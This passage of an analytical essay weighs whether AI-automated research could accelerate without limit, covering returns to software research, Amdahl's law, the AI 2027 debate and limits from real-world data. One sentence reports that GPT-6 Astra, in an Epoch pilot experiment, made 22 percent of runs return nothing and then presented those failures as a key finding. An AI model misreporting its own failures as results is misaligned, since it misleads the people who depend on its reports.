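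Only Davidson and Houlden's estimate in the table allows for fixed compute. When Ho and Whitfill make this correction by giving labour a third of the weight, all their central estimates fall below one. The estimate for language models falls to 0.63, and the top of its range is about 1.07. Labour would need a share of at least 0.53 to keep that central estimate above one. Redwood Research's range for the elasticity, 0.3 to 0.7, includes values on both sides of 0.53, so uncertainty about today's bottleneck alone leaves open whether the best estimate for language models implies acceleration.

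Davidson and Houlden reach a higher figure because they adjust upwards for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. This seems right in principle, since a better researcher can get more from each experiment, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. They put the chance that progress accelerates after automation at about 60 percent. That figure follows directly from their choice to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r between 0.4 and 3.6, since about 58 percent of that span lies above one.

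### Limits to software efficiency

The returns have to fall eventually. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best possible, and once researchers have found it, further work can't improve on it and r is zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think that this limit is only slightly above the level of the first fully automated researchers, because humans are probably just the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

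They also compare AI training with human learning. The brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow into a productive adult, which makes 10^24 operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI systems to automate research will have taken about 10^28 operations to train. Software that learned as efficiently as people do would therefore need 10,000 times less compute. This calculation counts only learning after birth, so it may overstate the room for improvement if people learn well largely because of evolution.

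Davidson and Houlden then guess how far software could go beyond human learning, for example with better data. They call this guess a massive remaining uncertainty. Including it, they put the total possible gain between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles and reaches zero when efficiency hits its limit.

In this model, acceleration can end early even if the limit is distant. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. Progress therefore accelerates only until software is ten times more efficient if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, or about 460 times more efficient if it is 16 away. After that, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for most of the distance, and even with the nearer limit,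 software becomes about 20,000 times more efficient before progress begins to slow. How long the acceleration lasts therefore depends at least as much on the starting value of r as on the distance to the limit.

The steady decline is a modelling choice, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be too aggressive or too conservative. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or they might drop long before then. Some parts of AI software have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If these are already 50 percent efficient, better ones can at most double the speed. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. As researchers reach the limits of some parts, overall returns will depend on whether the remaining parts can still be improved.

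### New research directions

Returns can also recover. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A new approach can bring new easy improvements because nobody has tuned it yet. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have sped up algorithmic progress in the same way. If automated researchers found new approaches often enough, r could stay steady for a long time even if each approach had diminishing returns.

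But some of the past renewal probably came from growing compute. Davidson points out in an online comment that each increase in hardware let researchers invent algorithms for a scale nobody had worked at before, so they may have been collecting the easy gains at each new scale. With fixed hardware, the supply of these easy gains would stop, which is a reason to expect lower returns than in the past. The evidence that the largest gains in language models grow with scale supports this concern.

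Eth and Davidson note that if AI systems take over research earlier, human researchers will have used up less of the available improvement, so r is more likely to be above one when the feedback begins.

### What past averages leave open

For language models, researchers have an average rate of software progress, not a detailed record like the one for Stockfish, and an average can hide a large change. Suppose that r was 2 during the first five doublings of research effort and 0.8 during the next five. Efficiency would have doubled 14 times, and anyone who saw only the beginning and the end would estimate an r of 1.4. They would expect progress to accelerate after automation, even though the current r of 0.8 points to a slowdown.

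The dates of the data cause another problem. Efficiency responds to faster growth in research input only after a delay, so the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is too low for a while after companies start hiring faster, as AI companies did after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Several estimates nevertheless compare staff growth since 2022 with efficiency gains mostly from the preceding decade.

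It is also unclear whose research to count. The transformer uses residual connections, a technique from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research it benefits from. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' own. If so, including it would raise the estimate of r.

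Even with better data, applying the equation to automated research would require extrapolation. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

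AI companies could learn more by recording how much research labour each new doubling of efficiency takes with experiment compute held fixed. If each doubling takes more than twice the labour of the last, r is below one at that level of compute. Repeated measurements would also show whether r is changing, which a single average cannot.

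## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But research consists of many tasks. AI systems do some of them far faster than people and others badly or not at all, so the tasks left to people could limit the speed of research as a whole.

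### Amdahl's law

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a computer program becomes when only part of it speeds up. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

Suppose AI speeds up 80 percent of research work tenfold. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. The work AI doesn't speed up now takes 71 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the most it could speed up is fivefold.

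The ceiling rises as AI takes on more of the work:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Halving the share of research work left to people doubles the maximum overall speed-up. Automating the last few percent matters most when AI is very fast. Raising the share of work that AI does from 95 to 99 percent increases the overall speed-up by a third if AI is 10 times faster than people, but triples it if AI is 100 times faster.

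Under Amdahl's law, bottlenecks can tighten or ease as AI improves. If AI keeps getting faster at the same 80 percent of tasks, each further gain speeds up research less. At first, one percent more speed on those tasks makes research about 0.8 percent faster. Once AI is ten times faster, the same improvement adds only 0.29 percent, and at a hundred times, 0.04 percent. But more capable AI also learns new tasks, which raises the maximum possible speedup. The net effect depends on whether AI speeds up at its existing tasks faster than it learns new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

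### The Baumol effect

Economists call a similar pattern the *Baumol effect*. When some kinds of work become much more productive and others don't, the slow kinds take up a growing share of total costs. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so it has become expensive relative to factory goods. Similarly, in the research example, the work that AI can't do grows from 20 to 71 percent of the total.

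The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones built this effect into a model of economic growth in which machines gradually take over tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this effect is why they emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Rapid progress at some tasks can't keep the whole economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind. Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links" and argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, although a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

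In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti apply a model of this kind to American economic history. They find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. The gain builds gradually, since a 3-point difference takes about 37 years to compound to a factor of three. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

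The model's forecasts are low by the standards of AI researchers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two of them, that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040 as a result.

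These figures are a poor guide to AI research. The whole economy includes construction, nursing and transport, where machines have to deal with the physical world and with people. Nearly all the work of an AI researcher happens on a computer, so AI may run into fewer weak links there. But as in the wider economy, a few tasks that are hard to automate could be enough to hold research back.

### Whether *AI 2027* bets against Amdahl's law

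*AI 2027* forecasts very large speed-ups. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or growth in compute, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work. Steve Newman (2025) collected the central estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The first two columns of figures below are from *AI 2027*, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

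| Stage | Time for humans alone | Progress multiplier at the start | Time at that multiplier | Most work AI could leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months | 20% |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 5 months | 0.4% |

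Newman argued that AI could fit well over a century of human research into less than two years, with the multiplier reaching 2,000 at the end, only if it accelerated nearly every detail of the process. AI companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and at a multiplier of 2,000, people could do no more than 0.05 percent of the original work.

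The *AI 2027* forecasters anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI system that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help implement them, when implementation takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law seems to limit this system to a twofold speed-up. But if each well-chosen experiment also taught researchers three times as much, progress could be up to six times faster. This is a real exception, because Amdahl's law covers only how long tasks take, not how good the results are. Newman replied that AI research involves many activities, and that overall progress isn't just the product of progress in each. Newman also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments only well after it could implement them, in which case the exception would not help much in the early stages.

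A commenter suggested that the law could work in AI's favour, because human researchers must also be slow at some critical task and AI might happen to be good at it. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no real help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Newman's arithmetic is right, and the limit holds even if the 150 activities include everything that people are slow at.

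Another reply accepted the example but pointed out that AI could do an activity only as well as people and still do it much faster. If AI systems did the last ten activities 30 times as fast as people, with no gain in quality, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. On this view, Amdahl's law is a serious constraint only where AI's work is too poor to use. Newman expected there to be such activities for some time. Large numbers of very fast agents might be worth little if they chose bad experiments, and people would have to keep choosing the experiments.

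Greenblatt then explained that the milestones rule out this situation by definition, because a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform human researchers even at the task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. In a follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But Newman also considered allowing more time to reach the milestones, since they were harder to meet than their names suggested.

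So the 1 percent of research work that is hardest to automate delays a milestone but does not reduce the multiplier after it. Forecasters who define their milestones this broadly must allow time for AI to learn the last and hardest tasks. The objection still applies to the superhuman coder, which only has to excel at engineering. By Amdahl's law, such a coder could multiply progress by five only if engineering took up at least 80 percent of research time, unless it also improved the experiments. One of Newman's critics conceded that the objection applies at this stage but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much.

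The remaining disagreement is about how uneven AI's abilities will be. Lifland expects fairly even progress. He argues that coding projects that take people months have few intermediate results that software can check, so an AI system could learn to do them only by learning to handle vague, hard-to-grade work in general. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would be close to a general intelligence, and would have to be built without the help of one. Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but conceded that this could be a failure of intuition.

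### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI asks whether AI research could keep accelerating even if people always had to do some of the tasks. The paper's model separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency rises when AI does a task it can already do better or with less compute.

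Let s be the share of tasks that AI can do, L the human research staff, and X the AI labour that a fixed set of chips can supply, measured in human researchers. Research output is then

R = [s^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it lies between zero and one, so the tasks are complements. If AI labour were unlimited, output would reach a ceiling of

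R_max = L / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, the ceiling is L/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. A higher σ raises the ceiling because abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 5 at σ = 0 and about 62 at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

Output also can't exceed L + X, the total amount of labour. The table uses σ = 0.61 and gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

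| AI labour, relative to the human staff | AI can do 80% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 52 | 960 |

When 80 percent of research tasks are automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output only about fivefold, because people can't keep up with the remaining tasks. Automating more tasks barely helps when there is only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, because the same AI labour is divided among more tasks. Research output becomes very large only if both AI labour and the share of tasks automated increase.

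To find out whether progress sustains itself, Tadepalli assumes that both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

X ∝ A^η and 1 − s = A^(−μ)

The first says that better technology makes the same chips do more research. The second says that each doubling of A removes the same fraction of the tasks still left to people. The human ceiling therefore grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and in the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of AI labour and this ceiling. Technology follows the Jones equation, with λ for duplicated work and β for improvements that get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if research output grows fast enough to overcome β, which gives two conditions:

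- r_E = λη/β > 1, for efficiency
- r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1, for capability

Neither can make up for a failure of the other. Acceleration doesn't require full automation, however. In this model people always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough that these tasks never stop the acceleration.

### Inferring the automated share from task lengths

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast the human share is shrinking. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that METR's software tasks represent AI research, and that the share of work hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k) when T is above some length.

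Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from 96 tasks that METR had people complete. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the work still left to people. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this to better software and the rest to more compute. The human share therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year, from software alone. Research staff has grown at about 0.86 a year, so

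r_C = 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

where 0.39 is 1 − σ. For efficiency, r_E is the 1.07 given earlier for the cost of running models.

Both estimates are above one, though r_E is only slightly above it. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI labour only about 2.1 times as abundant. If these estimates are right, the tasks that AI can't do become less and less of a constraint, and the supply of AI labour becomes the limit.

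The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest.

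Capability remains the weaker constraint under some large changes to the inputs. If σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, r_C falls to about 1.35, still above one. If k is instead 0.52, the value Tadepalli gets by fitting tasks longer than one hour rather than four, r_C falls to about 1.4. But with both changes, r_C is only about 0.5, and the human tasks would eventually stop the acceleration. Both inputs are uncertain, because no one has estimated σ for research tasks and the four-hour fit for k uses only 15 of the 96 tasks.

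A bigger problem is the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Newman's ten hard-to-automate activities might be short. A skilled editor can tell in minutes whether a story is good, and if AI can't make such judgements reliably, the ability to work on longer coding projects won't help it do so. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. If the tasks that remain for people are mostly untidy, each doubling of the time horizon will automate less than 60 percent of what is left.

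The model can't show whether this happens, because it assumes all elasticities are constant. If the last tasks are unusually hard to automate, μ falls as AI improves, and an r_C of 3.45 today is weak evidence about its later value. A shortage of experiment compute, which the model leaves out, could also stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold. The model also leaves out factors that would make acceleration more likely. Full automation would remove the capability condition, and the model would treat AI that chose research directions better than any human as only an efficiency gain on that task.

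### Growth spurts

AI's help may also be uneven across the things that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI helps to improve only one. If the compute costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part uses half of the compute, and AI makes the second part ten times more efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 50.5, and no further work on the second part can bring it below 50. Amdahl's law applies here to the computer's work, as it did earlier to the researchers' work.

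Gains in the second part add less to overall progress as that part improves. A one percent gain is worth 0.5 percent overall at the beginning, about 0.09 percent after the first tenfold improvement and 0.01 percent after the second. During the first improvement, the process may still look like the start of an explosion, because AI improves the algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI, and progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also begins to speed up work on the first part. A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves reaches a natural limit.

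AI will probably help most where results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster or finding better ways to prompt them. New architectures, the basic designs of models, are expensive to test and may benefit less. A company could therefore measure a real acceleration in AI progress and still be wrong to assume it will continue. To judge how long it will last, the company would need to know which kinds of algorithm are improving and what share of the total cost they account for.

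### Agents that pick the low-hanging fruit

Some limits on AI research agents appear even within a single problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. If a company spends x on human pickers, who find apples at rate p, and y on robots, who find them at rate q, then

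apples remaining = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

Suppose that robots can reach 60 percent of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. With p = 1 and q = 5, the apples remaining are:

| Amount spent | Robots only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

Robots lead at small budgets, but people overtake them at about 0.9. A second robot doesn't help once the first has cleared the lower branches. Similarly, one AI agent can do as much in a week as one person, while two agents do far less than two people.

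The best plan is to spend about 0.36 on robots, by which time half the apples are gone, and then switch to people. People alone would have needed 0.69 to get that far, so the robots save about 0.33. After the switch, people reduce the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as they would have without robots, so the company gets a head start but no lasting increase in speed. If the company measured its progress while using robots, it would see a large multiplier, which would disappear after the switch.

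Cunningham and Shetty show that, in terms of the Jones equation, the elasticity of human effort is constant in this model, while that of agent effort declines. The bottleneck therefore tightens as a company runs more copies of the same agent. A better agent reaches higher branches and produces another jump. If companies release new models often enough, the jumps may together look like a steady acceleration.

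The model leaves out some of AI's contribution. Agents also help human researchers work faster, and a human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find. If each new architecture came with hundreds of settings to tune, for example, agents would never run out of easy improvements, and their help could speed up progress permanently.

Some evidence suggests that AI is better at tuning existing training methods than at inventing new ones. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced the time to match GPT-2 by around 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking, and many were small adjustments to settings. Human researchers working on a similar problem had already invented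 Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21 percent on its own. Other developers have since used it to train much larger models.

METR (2026) measured the budget at which people overtake agents on that second problem, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each one percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave agents more than $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. Spending $3,000 on human labour buys an improvement of little more than one percent, so even the best agents added little to what people had already achieved.

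But the limit moved quickly. The apparent gains found by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, both from 2025, turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The test did not include more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Cunningham and Shetty calculate that progress can sustain itself without human help only if each generation of agents improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find, which nobody has measured for AI research as a whole.

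## Data and feedback from outside the laboratory

A computer can check many of the results of AI research, which is not true of most other work. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics, where software can check each attempt in seconds and failures do almost no harm. A business negotiation may take months, its outcome depends on other people, and someone bears the losses from mistakes. Once AI systems have mastered the tasks that software can check, further progress may depend mainly on feedback from the outside world, which faster researchers can't speed up.

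*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected companies to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two questions. One is how *sample-efficient* AI will be, meaning how well it learns a new task from limited data. The other is how much a field depends on serial experimentation, in which people need the result of one trial before designing the next.

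### Learning on the job or in simulation

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra debated this constraint in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to do so inside real organisations, on real tasks. Developers then have to wait for the data, and customers may not want to be test subjects while the system makes mistakes. He also found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because shopping involves real-world actions in which errors are costly.

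Cotra replied that more capable systems might transfer what they learn from fields where data is plentiful. After 10 million rounds of practice on video games, an AI system might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer. Cotra also suggested that unreliable agents may lack just one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own errors. A system that gained these could become reliable in many fields at once.

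Cotra's two figures would take very different amounts of time to reach. Suppose a company places 1,000 AI workers with customers, and each finishes one project a month. The company would collect 10,000 results in ten months, but 10 million would take more than 800 years. With 100,000 workers, it would collect 10,000 within the first month and 10 million after about eight years. Faster thinking would help little if the workers spent most of each month waiting for customers.

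Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games, or convincing simulations, would count against the speed limit. For him, the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, that a company had developed almost entirely in a laboratory. A general assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights by 2026 would also be a big shift. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in forms, organises calendars and looks for apartments. The model scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is close to the assistant Narayanan had in mind, but a score of 72.6 percent still allows for many failures and doesn't measure how much real-world data the training took.

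### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI progress separates *narrow capabilities*, which help improve algorithms, from *broad capabilities*, which raise economic output. In the model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so research could keep accelerating while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. They call this division a strong simplification, since an AI system that is good at improving algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and other programming.

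In their model, the growth of broad capabilities depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over:

growth of broad capabilities = φ × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Here φ, the pass-through, is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from one percent better algorithms. Let E be the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent, including the help from better narrow capabilities. Let S be the percentage change in φ for the same one percent rise. Then

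- algorithmic progress accelerates if E > 1,
- broad capabilities accelerate if E + S > 1.

The table uses illustrative values of 1.2 for E and −0.3 for S. Every figure is a multiple of its present value.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
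| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

In the last row, algorithms improve four times as fast as today, but broad capabilities grow half as fast as today. Broad capabilities slow down only because the pass-through falls. If it were low but constant, their growth would start at a lower rate but still quadruple. So evidence that AI is worse at messy work than at code is not enough to show that outside feedback becomes a tighter constraint.

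The pass-through would fall if better algorithms and outside data were complements and the data grew slowly. It could also rise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples during use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that S is close to zero for AI capabilities in general, because measured capability has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But capability here is measured by an index of benchmark scores, which is weak evidence about work that benchmarks leave out. Companies also added data as they added compute, so we can't tell from this trend what happens when algorithms improve and outside data does not. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

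### An AI cut off from the economy

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI doing automated research in an isolated data centre would raise its benchmark scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

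According to Reed, AI systems become good at what they practise, but companies lack the data to train them on most tasks. The internet contains a great deal of advice about running a business or winning an election, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because a program on the internet is the work itself rather than advice about it. Better sample efficiency can't help where no relevant data exists. Simulation can't help either, because an AI system can't judge its own practice in a field it doesn't yet understand. Some facts, such as what customers will buy, don't exist until somebody offers them a product.

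There is good evidence that marking AI agents' work is a problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects. The developers adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, whose work people accepted about 3 percent of the time. The judge then accepted 18.8 percent of the projects by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, while people accepted 8.3 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9 and 6.3 percent. A company that relied on this judge would have thought its newest models were two to three times as successful as they were.

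But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, and a company choosing between two training methods only needs to know which is better. The ranking might become less accurate if the company trained its models to satisfy the judge, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The claim about practice is harder to test. Reed points out that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. In *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI reports that within six months the best models went from struggling at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. So weakness at a complex game can disappear quickly, but a company could let its models practise such a game millions of times, which it could not do with an election.

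Reed's argument is least convincing where it dismisses sample efficiency. People who start a new job have no record of doing it either, yet they learn it from a few months' experience. An AI system that learned as quickly would still need some access to the outside world, but not much. Reed replies that isolated AI researchers could not develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could keep some subjects out of training, such as particular games or programming languages, and measure how quickly the AI learned them. These tests would be an imperfect substitute for a workplace, but the researchers could use them to improve the learning method.

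AI companies can also get more feedback as they gain customers, if those customers agree to share their data. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. However, much of this revenue may come from coding, where outside feedback matters least.

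Reed accepts that Anthropic learns from being its own customer for coding and for some marketing and legal work. Reed's argument is therefore compatible with AI research itself accelerating. It concerns what the resulting systems could do elsewhere, and how soon.

### Gains on messier work

METR's time horizons have grown quickly, but they are measured on unusually tidy tasks. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when evaluators scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Progress is uneven even in subjects where software can check the work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

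Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models met 65 percent of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Mistakes like this would also slow AI research, so poor judgement can limit narrow as well as broad progress.

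In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard. But a test that counts only complete success can hide progress until a model is almost good enough for a company to use. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

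On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, the share that AI completes at least as well as a professional rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year. Some of the gain came from better software around the models and larger budgets. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, compared with $50 for most models. It also found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models still could not do music transcription, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. This is a reason for caution in using time horizons to estimate how much work AI can automate outside software.

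These results show that AI is improving at messy work, but they don't show whether the pass-through (how much AI improves at messy work for each gain on checkable tasks) is rising or falling. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) comes closest to measuring this, by comparing 21 language models' coding skill with their skill at controlling robots. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, and models released before October mostly lie close to a single trend line. A constant pass-through would produce roughly this pattern.

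The newest leading models do much better with robots than their coding skill predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above its predicted level, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm this. If so, much of the recent jump comes from that training rather than from coding skill carrying over to robots. Results for two Google models support this explanation, since Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon but only slightly better with robots. On one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes only a tenth of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about half an hour.

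### How much data a new task takes

Outside feedback would become less of a constraint if newer models needed less real-world data to learn each new task. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same unfamiliar job and counting how many attempts each took to reach a professional standard. In 2025 Cotra looked for a reproducible measurement of this kind and found none satisfactory, partly because it is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know the material. The evidence since then is mostly indirect.

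In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. People encounter about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For each new skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. Larger models would not solve the problem, because under a standard formula for language model training, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

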